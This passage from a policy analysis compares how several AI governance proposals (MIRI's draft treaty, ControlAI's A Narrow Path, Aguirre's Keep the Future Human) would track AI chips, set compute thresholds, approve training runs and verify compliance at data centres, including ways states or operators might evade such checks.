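A complete register would soon go out of date if factories could sell chips to anyone. Article VI of MIRI's draft requires monitoring of each new AI chip from fabrication, through testing, packaging, sale and transport, to installation in a declared cluster. The monitoring also covers factories that make high-bandwidth memory. If the Technical Body can't track a factory's output, the factory has to stop making AI chips until the Technical Body can.

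Sales of chips to and between member states have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members have a presumption of denial. The rules for chip-making equipment are stricter, and even a transfer between members needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues explain that this is because a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave with the factories, whereas AI chips typically last only a few years. The Council may also limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, so that no state can stockpile them.

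Articles V and VI conflict slightly. Article V lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites, but Article VI has monitors follow all new AI chips until they are in declared clusters. Taken literally, Article VI would prevent a small owner from replacing an old chip with a new one. This is probably unintended, because Article V also has states watch chip sales for signs that someone is assembling a new cluster.

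Koopmanschap and Barten expect production tracking to remain workable even if the agreement's compute threshold falls, because so few companies make AI chips. If every new chip is tracked, the authorities only have to search for chips made before the agreement began. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that a lower threshold makes it easier to divert chips in transit, since a violation then takes fewer of them. At MIRI's registration threshold, three eight-chip servers diverted from a shipment would be enough to create an unregistered cluster.

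### Licences and reports in the other plans

The compute licence in ControlAI's brief on national regulators would apply to cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. They would have to check their customers and track their hardware. At 16-bit peak speed, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is about 101 H100s. The brief doesn't specify a number format, and if the regulator used the chips' 8-bit speed, the threshold would be about 50. The brief also doesn't specify whether a cloud provider's sites count separately or together. Ten sites with 30 H100s each would need a licence if counted together but not if counted separately.

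The customer checks would show a regulator who is renting the chips, which MIRI's register of chips and locations would not. On the other hand, Koopmanschap and Barten find no tracking of chip production in *A Narrow Path*, which has the same 10¹⁷ threshold, so its regulators would depend more on companies to report their own clusters.

*A Narrow Path* also has an upper speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,100 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They list it as a prohibition, while the lower threshold only triggers licensing. MIRI's draft sets no fixed maximum for a registered site. A site with 100,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's training cap in under three hours, so the draft depends on continuous monitoring and the ability to shut the site down quickly. Under the speed limit in *A Narrow Path*, one site would need more than three years to reach that plan's much higher training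 cap. This gives other countries far more warning, but owners of larger data centres would have to split them up or slow them down. Splitting them up would make the limit largely ineffective unless a rule defined when linked sites count as one.

Aguirre's Keep the Future Human would require the custodian of AI hardware to report the total computation it has performed, at first to a US agency and later also to an international one. Eventually the hardware would report directly. Hardware in a cluster with high-speed connections that can do 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about 1,010 H100s, would also need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing. A separate limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to how fast an AI system runs, so a larger data centre could be legal if it ran several unconnected systems.

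A register of chip locations becomes wrong as soon as someone secretly moves a chip, but a meter built into the chip moves with it. Aguirre thinks manufacturers could meet many of his requirements with software updates to existing hardware, though he expects durable solutions to need new chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that updates would be enough, because an owner could decline to install them. They want to know where the chips are before relying on any software inside them.

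*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) largely lets states decide which clusters to report. They must report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but the treaty doesn't give a number for "large" or set a deadline or a schedule for updates. It defines advanced hardware as chips that can be used to build systems above 10²¹ FLOP. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about 12 days, so nearly every AI chip qualifies. A state could claim to have complied whether it listed every cluster of 50 chips or only those above 50,000.

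### How long a cluster at each line would take

The lines are easier to compare by how long a cluster of that size would need to reach the cap. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips train in 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. Since an H100 does 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the two factors cancel, and each chip completes about 990 trillion operations per second. The time is then simply:

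time in seconds = FLOP allowed ÷ 16-bit peak speed of the cluster (FLOP/s)

For 16 H100s and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, this gives 10²⁴ ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶), or about 63 million seconds (two years). The table applies the same assumption to the other plans and counts each 8-bit operation as one FLOP.

| Line | H100s | Duty above the line | Time to the plan's lower threshold | Time to the plan's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
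| MIRI, 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Register, monitored site | 7.3 days (10²² FLOP) | 2 years (10²⁴ FLOP) |
| *A Narrow Path*, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 101 | Licence | 3.2 years (10²⁵ FLOP) | 317 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |
| Aguirre, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,010 | Remote permission | 116 days (10²⁵ FLOP) | 32 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |
| *A Narrow Path*, 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,100 | Prohibited | 12 days (10²⁵ FLOP) | 3.2 years (10²⁷ FLOP) |

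With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation, every duration in the table would be two and a half times as long, but the ratios between the plans would stay the same.

The owner of 16 unregistered H100s could fairly easily ignore MIRI's lower threshold, since no inspector would be watching. MIRI accepts this because Scher and colleagues think the training 16 chips can do in a realistic time probably poses little risk, as long as the ban on AI research also works.

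MIRI's cap on post-training would be easier to evade. Sixteen H100s can do 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so someone could download a model and train it beyond the legal limit in less than three months. The largest open models need too much memory to train easily on so few chips, but many smaller ones would fit.

### Whether 16 chips is too few

A 16-chip threshold looks very small compared with the clusters that train leading models. If the largest training runs use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years to repeat one, or 100 years if training methods became ten times more efficient. If the only aim were to keep unregistered clusters from matching such a model within two years, even with the better methods, the threshold could be 800 chips.

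This objection assumes that models become dangerous somewhere beyond today's frontier. MIRI does not assume this, and its cap is 500 times lower than the run in the example. If one accepts that cap, 16 chips is not a very strict threshold. With a threshold of 64 chips, an unregistered cluster could reach the cap in six months, and with ControlAI's 101, in less than four. To make reaching the cap take 317 years, as *A Narrow Path* does, MIRI would have to require registration of anything faster than a tenth of an H100, which would include many home computers.

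Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s partly because lower thresholds are harder to enforce. They think authorities can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips but may find it quite difficult to locate one with fewer than 100. Very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, so the threshold exempts nearly all hobbyists. They also say the agreement might eventually need a threshold of eight, which would double the time needed to reach the cap from two years to four.

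The burden falls mainly on universities and small companies with 16 to 100 chips, which would have to send their equipment to another site. Whether this burden is justified depends almost entirely on whether the cap should be as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Aguirre's cap, there is little reason to collect such small clusters.

The threshold would also apply to more people over time. It is a fixed computing speed, so as chips get faster, fewer are needed to reach it. One GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of NVIDIA chips that works as a single large server, already exceeds it. If the price of computing speed halved three times, equipment at the threshold would cost about $62,500, and many more small firms would own enough to have to register.

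Better training methods would require a lower threshold just as faster chips made the existing one more burdensome. Scher and colleagues point out that their threefold yearly gain in efficiency would also cut the size of cluster that needs monitoring by two-thirds each year. A threshold of sixteen chips would fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. They don't want to monitor consumer computers and doubt that anyone could, which is one of their reasons for restricting research.

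### Training spread over many small sites

A registration threshold based on cluster size relies on large training runs needing their chips in one place. Chips usually exchange results constantly during training, which requires fast connections. Some newer methods have groups of chips exchange results only occasionally, so slower connections between distant sites can be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten include this kind of low-bandwidth training among the developments that make a compute threshold harder to maintain.

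Ten sites with 16 H100s each could together reach MIRI's cap in 73 days, or in about five months if poor connections halved their speed. MIRI's draft would treat them as one cluster because they work together, and it forbids owners to divide or rotate chips to avoid registration. But no single site would be large enough to have to register on its own. If the registration threshold were lowered to eight chips, the same project would just need 20 sites.

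High caps are much less vulnerable to this. If no speed were lost, reaching the cap within a year would take two clusters at MIRI's line, 32 at Aguirre's and 317 at the licensing line in *A Narrow Path*. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip, the chips would cost roughly $1 million for MIRI's line and $1 billion for the other two.

Tracking buyers or individual chips would help more than lowering the size threshold for registration. Sales records could reveal that one buyer had acquired 160 chips, even if they went to ten addresses. Aguirre's custodians would report computation wherever it took place, but his requirement for remote permission applies only to clusters with high-speed connections and could miss a network with slower ones. MIRI expects few chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the covered clusters and begun to track new production. If MIRI is wrong,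 the total number of unregistered chips would matter much more than the limit on each site.

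## What a developer must report and who approves a run

Suppose a company wants to train a new model with 10²³ FLOP, using 100 H100s in a registered data centre. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take about 29 days. The run is within MIRI's cap but ten times its reporting threshold, so the company's government must report it in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it. ControlAI would not require a licence, and Aguirre would require nothing based on the run's size. Their main requirements begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, so they would apply to a run of 10²⁶, which MIRI would ban.

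### The report and the two signatures

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues makes the state responsible for reporting. Its report to the Coalition Technical Body must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The Technical Body's staff may examine the code and data at the site or through a secure arrangement the Technical Body has approved, and they may ask for more documents. If they don't get enough access to the data, the Technical Body can refuse the run for that reason alone.

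The FLOP estimate is the easy part. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one can measure training computation early in a model's development and that outsiders can verify it. For language models, engineers commonly use the approximation

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. If the company's model has 10 billion parameters, 10²³ FLOP is enough to train it on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The company chooses both numbers before it starts, so its estimate should be close.

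Checking the data is much harder. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 40,000 working years to read it all, so the Technical Body would have to search it with software and read samples. One thing Scher and colleagues want reviewers to look for is material meant to teach a model to automate AI research. Searching and sampling might be enough to find a large collection of such material but could easily miss a small one.

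Inspectors representing the two governments must then approve the run in writing at the training facility. They check that the code uses only methods on the Technical Body's approved list. Either country's inspectors may refuse or demand changes, and the article doesn't specify grounds for refusal or set a deadline. In MIRI's earlier annotated draft, thirty days of silence counted as consent. In this version the run can't start until the inspectors approve it, so a company could wait longer for approval than the 29 days its training would take.

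Both governments will be tempted to use the veto for commercial advantage. If Chinese inspectors refuse an American company's run without good reason, American inspectors can do the same to a Chinese company, so each side has some reason to be fair. A company in France or India lacks this protection because its government has no veto. Its government could raise a dispute under Article XI, which allows 36 hours for an acknowledgement and five days for an explanation. An unresolved dispute goes to the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so the state that refused the run could also block the appeal.

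Setting a deadline and requiring written reasons would reduce this problem without removing the veto. The draft lets the Technical Body create a presumption of approval for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology. But Article IV requires explicit approval from two sets of inspectors for every run above the threshold, and it is unclear whether the presumption would bind them.

### Changes, checkpoints and pauses

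Engineers usually make changes during a long training run. They may lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) when training becomes unstable, go back to a saved copy after a fault, or change the mix of data. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Technical Body approves a set of small changes before training starts, and the developer must report each one it makes. These changes could cover most routine repairs. The draft has no procedure for larger changes, such as adding a new body of data in the third week. Presumably the developer would need fresh approval, and its chips would stand idle while it waited.

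Reinforcement learning fits the procedure less well. Much of its training data consists of the model's own attempts at problems, which it produces during the run. The company can submit the problems and the program that scores the answers in advance, but it can't submit "all training data", so it couldn't properly report the run if Article IV were read literally. An annex could instead require the problems and scoring program beforehand and a record of the attempts afterwards. The FLOP estimate is also less certain, because the compute used depends partly on the length of the answers, which can grow as the model learns to reason.

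Keep the Future Human proposes that a remote governor license training in limited amounts, which would better suit runs that change partway through. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, and the governor licenses it in steps of 10²⁴ FLOP. The run would need a hundred permissions, one about every seven hours. The developer could report its changes at each step, and the governor could stop the run by withholding the next permission. But nobody could test a model thoroughly every seven hours, and automatic permissions would limit computation without showing what the model had learned.

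The essay also proposes "attested training", in which the training process produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computation that went into a model. This would catch a developer who reported one dataset and used another. An inspector would still have to judge whether the reported dataset was acceptable. Such proofs are also not yet ready for use in governance.

Under MIRI's draft, human monitors would watch the run. The Technical Body may ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, during training and at the end. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause until it judges the run safe to continue. The order may cover a whole class of runs, so an alarming result at one company could stop runs at other companies that use the same method. The draft doesn't define what counts as worrisome, though it leaves the details of monitoring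 to an annex.

The pause power has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. Article III gives each member of the Executive Council a veto over the Technical Body's decisions, including pause orders, so either the United States or China could apparently cancel a pause. The other country's inspectors have an explicit right to refuse approval before training but none to withdraw it later. Both governments must therefore agree before a run can start, but one of them may be able to keep it going after the Technical Body has found something alarming. An agreement meant to prevent catastrophe should make it harder, not easier, to continue a run at that point. Pause orders could work like the Director-General's urgent changes to the FLOP thresholds, which under the draft stand for thirty days before the Council has to approve them.

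A state that discovers a run above the thresholds that has not gone through this procedure must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the Technical Body's approval. This would apply to a developer who started a run below 10²² FLOP and let it grow past that point.

### Testing the finished model

Once the company has trained its model, Article XIII lets the Technical Body require tests, which the Body's officials would run at its facilities or in a monitored cluster. Other governments may learn which tests the officials ran and receive a summary of the results. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the START I treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union shared nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

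These tests are mainly meant to show whether the agreement's limits still work. If this year's models can do with 10²³ FLOP of training what last year's needed 10²⁴ FLOP to do, training methods have become ten times more efficient despite the research ban, and the thresholds should probably be lowered. The Technical Body would also track new ways of getting better performance from existing models, since a new prompting method could make a model much more capable without further training.

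Article XIII doesn't specify what happens to a particular model that does alarmingly well on its tests. Article IV allows the Technical Body to pause a training run, but neither article explicitly lets it block a finished model's release. The Director-General may tell governments or the public about the model if this might reduce the risk of human extinction. MIRI can partly justify the gap, because it sets its cap below the level at which it expects models to be dangerous and includes the tests in case that expectation is wrong. But if it is wrong, the first evidence might well come from a finished model, and the Technical Body would need a way to stop its release.

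### What ControlAI would ask of a larger run

*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The licence would presumably come from a national authority, since the plan's first phase relies on national law. The licensing procedure described here comes from a separate ControlAI brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*.

Under the brief, the applicant's plans for reducing risk and shutting the system down must match the commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A national regulator decides on the application. ControlAI would create this regulator from the country's existing AI safety institute. An AI Safety Board defines the thresholds and capabilities that determine who needs a licence, with advice from a scientific group. The board can also order a developer to shut down a model.

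The brief sets no expiry date for a licence. A developer can lose its licence by breaking one of the prohibitions on dangerous abilities, in which case the regulator may also delete the system and pursue criminal charges. The prohibitions also apply below the licensing threshold, so they would cover the company with the 10²³ FLOP run. One forbids building any system without a safety case, a strong argument that the AI won't use the abilities that cause concern. Another bars AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems.

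Both prohibitions would be hard to apply to a training run. A safety case written before training would depend largely on the developer's plans for monitoring and shutdown, because there would be no model to test. Scher and colleagues note that some large technology companies say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code. If AI wrote part of the training program for the 10²⁶ FLOP run, a strict regulator could treat that as one AI developing another and refuse the licence, while a lenient one might apply the ban only to AI that works without human direction. The brief doesn't specify which interpretation is right, and the choice could determine whether any leading company qualifies for a licence.

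ControlAI's campaign also calls for companies to demonstrate, before running an AI, that it won't use forbidden capabilities. For ordinary pre-training, a company could do this after the training run. But reinforcement learning requires running the model during training, so the company would need its evidence much earlier.

MIRI's procedure is more intrusive for a run of 10²³ FLOP than ControlAI's is for a run a thousand times larger. MIRI's inspectors would read the code and examine the data, while developers under ControlAI's brief would mainly submit plans. A regulator could demand more under its general powers, but a company could not tell from the brief what evidence would be enough.

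### Aguirre's tiers and the conditional treaty

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a company operating in the United States to register a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a database kept by a US agency, regardless of what the model can do. It adds requirements that depend on how many of three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence) the system has in a strong form.

| System | Before training | Before release |
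|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; may need an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent safety audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, and features such as a permanent killswitch |
| Above Aguirre's compute caps | Banned | Banned |

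Aguirre classes GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor strongly intelligent, so its abilities alone would not have triggered any requirements before training. A successor trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might turn out to be strong in generality, autonomy and intelligence, in which case the developer should have had a plan approved before starting, but the developer can't be certain of this until the model exists. A careful developer would submit a plan for every very large run, while a careless one could predict a weaker system and only register. The regulator needs a rule for uncertain cases, perhaps one that assumes the highest tier above a certain amount of computation. The requirements before release depend less on prediction, because auditors can test the trained model.

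The conditional AI safety treaty relies even more on testing. Above its computation threshold, *International Agreements on AI Safety* would require audits of a developer's models, its information security and how the organisation is run. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, an essay promoting the treaty, would also have these institutes decide when a model's abilities are too close to loss of human control.

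Those institutes would be working with unreliable tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that changing the wording of a prompt can greatly change a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. It cites the UK's institute, which said that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe. Even a clear result can be hard to interpret. The paper also reports Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

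The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Righetti assumes that officials must show a model is dangerous, and he suggests designing tests that would convince them, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. The review contrasts this with *Taking control*, which would make developers provide positive evidence of safety. Today's tests can't easily prove either danger or safety, so the first rule would let most runs proceed, while the second, applied strictly, would stop most large runs. ControlAI's safety-case requirement follows the second rule, so a strict regulator might impose something close to MIRI's halt without setting a cap, while a lenient one might stop almost nothing.

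Other plans would bar companies from doing the largest runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes Bilge's draft treaty, under which only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Taking control* proposes a similar consortium for models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Under these plans, no company would need a rival government's permission for a large run, but someone would still have to decide which runs the laboratory could do.

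### How many runs would need approval

MIRI's procedure would cover many more runs than ControlAI's. There are probably many more runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP than the 50 to 100 models above MIRI's cap, because smaller runs are cheaper and MIRI also counts fine-tuning and failed attempts.

Most ordinary fine-tuning would still fall below the reporting threshold. For example, a business that adapts a 70-billion-parameter model using 10 million tokens of its own documents would use about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the approximation above, less than a two-thousandth of the threshold. It would need around 24 billion tokens to reach the threshold. Developers who need approval would mostly be those training new models or doing heavy further training.

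Approving runs could still take a lot of work. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s can do 10²² FLOP in seven hours, or about 1,250 such runs a year. If each approval takes one American and one Chinese inspector a week, and inspectors work 45 weeks a year, a thousand runs would need about 45 inspectors, which is easily affordable. A hundred thousand runs would need about 4,400. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and the inspectors would need many of the same skills.

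MIRI's definition of a run would reduce the number of reports somewhat, because a large search over different settings counts as one run. Inspectors could also approve a standard training program once and then check only the changes. Developers with small, unregistered clusters might fare worst. Sixteen H100s can pass 10²² FLOP in a few weeks at most, and inspectors from two governments would then have to visit the site, even though it doesn't need to be registered. Most such developers would probably find it easier to rent chips in a monitored data centre.

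### Protecting code and personal data

Some of the people examining the company's code would work for governments whose own companies compete with it. Article IV requires supervision, logs of who has looked at the data, and protections against copying. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices off site. Scher and colleagues intend these rules to protect trade secrets, classified data, and medical and banking records, among other things. Under Article XIII, states may not access models they did not train unless the owner allows it.

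Article X is difficult to reconcile with these protections. It requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. If a company hands over a checkpoint, Article X therefore appears to entitle both governments to a copy of the model, even though Article XIII bars them from having one without the owner's permission. One could argue that Article X doesn't cover training data that staff only look at on site, because the Technical Body never receives it.

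A sentence giving Article XIII priority would remove the contradiction, but it would also make it harder for the two governments to check compliance independently. They are supposed to do so because neither is expected to trust the other or rely entirely on an international body. If the Technical Body can withhold models and code, the governments' analysts may have to accept its summary of the evidence they most want to see. Analysts from both governments could instead examine the checkpoint together at a secure site, without either side taking a copy.

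If runs above the reporting threshold may use only training methods on an approved list, their code should contain few secret inventions and so be less sensitive. A company's data and exact settings could still be valuable, and a skilled inspector can remember a useful idea without copying a file. Scher and colleagues point out that staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency face criminal penalties for leaks. Their own draft requires precautions but specifies no penalty for leaking training data.

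Inspections could also expose personal data. If a hospital trains a model on patient records, a patient may object to any foreign official seeing their file, even if access logs show which inspector opened it. Article IV would not address this objection, because it protects against unauthorised disclosure and this disclosure would be authorised. Hospitals could remove names and other identifying details before both training and inspection, so that inspectors would see exactly the data the model used. This would not work for every dataset, and governments might have to change their privacy laws to allow inspection of the rest.

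### Starting with notice alone

MIRI's staged route to the agreement would require advance notice, a much lighter duty, before it required any approvals. Scher and colleagues would apply this duty to both training runs and deployments above thresholds that the United States and China agree on. Each year, the two governments would also confidentially disclose the purpose and capabilities of their most consequential AI systems, the hardware each system runs on, and the location and capacity of the data centres, but not model weights or algorithms.

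Notice of training runs would give both governments practice before either had to show the other its companies' code. For example, notice of a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 100,000 H100s implies about a month of heavy use at a very large site. Intelligence agencies could compare this with the site's power consumption and learn how reliable the estimates are. They could not tell from power consumption what the model was learning, and neither government would yet have the right to stop the run.

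## How commercial computing continues at registered clusters

A cloud company with 10,000 H100s in a registered data centre could keep most of its business under MIRI's draft. It could run chatbots for its customers, even on models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, provided those models existed before the agreement. It could rent out chips for weather forecasting or film rendering, and customers could train small models without approval as long as each run stayed below 10²² FLOP. Scher and colleagues would also let customers in countries outside the agreement rent the chips, since inspectors would monitor their use, though a ban on such rentals is one of their fallback options.

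The same chips could quickly be switched to a forbidden use. On MIRI's assumptions about training speed, 10,000 H100s take 17 minutes to perform 10²² FLOP and 28 hours to reach the cap of 10²⁴. Monthly inspections would probably miss such a use, so Article VII requires operators to accept continuous on-site checks of total chip use. It lists possible methods and leaves the choice to the Coalition Technical Body.

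### Declaring the work and repeating a sample

The operator would declare what its chips did, for example that 2,000 of them ran a certain chatbot all week. Inspectors could then repeat some of the declared work and check whether the results match. For a training run, the operator would keep the data, settings, random numbers and regular saved copies of the model, so that someone else could redo any short stretch of the run (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

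Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work. If a share f of the declared pieces is false and inspectors repeat n pieces at random, then

chance of catching at least one false piece = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To hide a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within 90 days, the company with 10,000 chips would have to misreport about 1.3 per cent of its capacity. Inspectors who repeated 230 pieces would catch this 95 times out of 100. If each piece is one chip working for an hour, that is 230 chip-hours out of 21.6 million. A company with 100,000 chips would need to misreport only 0.13 per cent, so inspectors would have to repeat about 2,300 pieces for the same chance of catching it, which would still take little computing time.

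The formula assumes that a false piece always fails when somebody repeats it, and most of the difficulty lies in that assumption. A model can give slightly different answers when it runs twice on the same question, so inspectors need a way to tell harmless variation from a lie. An operator could also declare real work but exaggerate how much computing it took. Scher and Thiergart give the example that chips often redo calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. If an operator claimed this extra work without doing it, it could use the difference for five runs at MIRI's cap.

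*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), proposes comparing the declared work with measurements of the whole data centre. Power meters would show roughly how hard the chips had worked, and engineers would estimate how efficiently the declared jobs could have run. Any computing that the declarations didn't explain would be a possible violation.

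Under MIRI's cap, the company with 10,000 chips could leave no more than 1.3 per cent of its computing unexplained over 90 days, or 0.3 per cent over a year if a cheat spread the work out that long. Estimates of power use and efficiency would have to be accurate to about 1 per cent across many different jobs. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow much rougher accounts.

### Power readings, cameras and resident inspectors

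Power meters and network sensors appeal to operators because they reveal little about the code, yet they can give a rough idea of what the chips are doing. In Scher and Thiergart's illustrative figures, training uses about 40 per cent of a chip's peak speed and inference about 20 per cent. But a government that wanted to cheat could slow its training to 20 per cent so that it looked like inference. The 28-hour run would then take about twice as long, which would do little to deter cheating.

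Scher and Thiergart suggest making the readings harder to fake by briefly letting inspectors see the code. While inspectors confirm that the chips are running a particular chatbot, they record its pattern of power use and network traffic. Afterwards they watch only the readings and ask to see the code again if the pattern changes. An operator trying to cheat would have to imitate that pattern closely, instead of just imitating inference in general. Researchers have classified computing jobs from such readings, but not while a government was trying to fool them.

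Cameras and seals are meant to show whether anybody has moved chips or changed the cables. Scher and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Their precedent for resident inspectors is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places two in each commercial power plant.

Two inspectors per site might not be enough, because keeping one American and one Chinese inspector there at all hours would take about eight people working 40-hour weeks. A thousand sites would need more than 8,000 inspectors, which helps explain why MIRI wants to gather small clusters into fewer buildings.

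### Why a slow network can block training

Article VII also lets the Technical Body restrict the hardware so that it remains good for permitted work but performs poorly on forbidden work. The most developed proposal would limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data.

To train a large model quickly, developers usually put copies of it on many groups of chips. Each group processes different data, and then the groups combine their parameter updates. Every exchange involves roughly one number per parameter. A group answering customers' questions sends far less, because only text goes in and out.

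Scher and Thiergart calculate the bandwidth needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, running on pods of 128 H100s. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange is about 810 gigabytes. A training step takes about 6.2 seconds, so each pod must send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. For inference, they estimate that a pod could process 40,000 input tokens a second, which needs only 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth.

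A determined cheat could bring the bandwidth needed for training closer to what inference needs. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange their changes a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold, reducing the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes a second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which is slightly more than inference needs but only about a hundredth of what the disguised training run would need, so the run would take roughly a hundred times as long.

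Splitting the model's layers between pods wouldn't get around the limit either. The pods would have to pass along intermediate results for every token, and even with hundredfold compression they could process only about 1,250 tokens a second, compared with 2.6 million in Meta's training.

Inspectors could check most of this by looking at the cables and switches, without seeing any code. Loading the Llama model through such a slow connection would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Services that produce images or video might not work at all under the limit. Someone might hide a radio in a pod to get around it. A 5G phone can transmit data at about 500 times the proposed limit, so the pods might need metal enclosures that block radio signals.

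A bigger problem for MIRI is that a single pod could exceed the training cap. On MIRI's assumptions, 128 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 91 days and reach the post-training cap of 10²³ in nine, however slow their connections to other pods. Pods of 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and could still run the Llama model, though less efficiently. The proposal suits a cap so high that thousands of chips would have to work together to exceed it. Under MIRI's cap, inspectors would also have to check what happens inside each pod.

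The draft's other hardware limits are less developed. A limit on arithmetic speed could slow training more than inference, because memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate an answer. But processing a long document takes a lot of arithmetic, so customers who submit long documents would notice a slowdown. Limits on numerical precision could allow non-AI work to continue. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so chips restricted to 64-bit arithmetic could still run weather forecasts but would train models slowly.

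### Training that consists mostly of inference

Bandwidth limits depend on training and inference being different activities, but developers increasingly mix them. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the cost of training could shift to inference, with models producing high-quality text for other models to learn from. Slow connections would not prevent this, because they can still carry text.

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem, since the model spends much of its training attempting tasks. If nine-tenths of the computation goes into these attempts, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses only 10²³ FLOP to update the parameters. One 128-chip pod could make those updates in nine days. The other pods would generate the attempts, and their network traffic would resemble that of pods serving customers. Each would send out about 17 kilobytes of text a second, well within the limit.

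The limit would still make reinforcement learning slower and more awkward, but wouldn't prevent it. The pods producing attempts need updated copies of the model, or they would keep using an old version. They could get a full copy every 48 hours, when the fast connection opens, but developers would normally want to update them much more often. Sending only 1 per cent of the parameters over the slow connection would take about 18 hours. The limit would hinder a developer even less if they generated all the text first and trained on it later.

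To catch this, inspectors would need to know what the text was for. Thousands of attempts at the same mathematics problem look quite different from customers' questions, but a person or trusted software would have to read the text to tell them apart. Reading it would remove much of the privacy that made bandwidth limits attractive.

### Which checks are ready

Scher and Thiergart rated each method's feasibility and estimated how long it would take to develop. The table gives their estimates for the methods that matter most at a registered cluster.

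| Method | What it could show | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching chips off | The chips are doing nothing | High | Under 1 year |
| Register of declared work | What the operator claims to have run | High | Under 1 year |
| Bandwidth limits | Separate pods are not training together | High | Under 2 years |
| Power and network patterns, after a look at the code | The chips are still doing approved work | High | Under 2 years |
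| Repeating a sample | The declared work took place | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
| Chips that can only do inference | The chips are not training a model | Medium | 1 to 4 years |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | Whether the chip is following the rules | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

These are estimates of working time, so the years since 2024 count only if somebody has been developing the methods. The methods that would reveal the most while protecting secrets are also the slowest to develop. For example, repeating a sample of the computation requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the code, and chips that neither suspects the other of tampering with. Existing chips sold for inference don't solve the problem, because engineers can adapt some of them for training.

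Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in several independent ways, but that cheats could probably get around both built-in chip features and external monitoring devices until research advances substantially. Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, need much less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

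The study also covers operations larger than MIRI's cap would allow, with thousands of chips running for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap. A method that reliably detects a project of that size could miss a smaller one that MIRI would still forbid.

While the technology is immature, inspectors could read the code themselves, which Scher and Thiergart think can often replace technical methods. An agreement that started soon would probably depend on such inspections. Companies would have to let foreign officials read their most valuable software until better methods were developed.

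### Switching chips off, and the military exception

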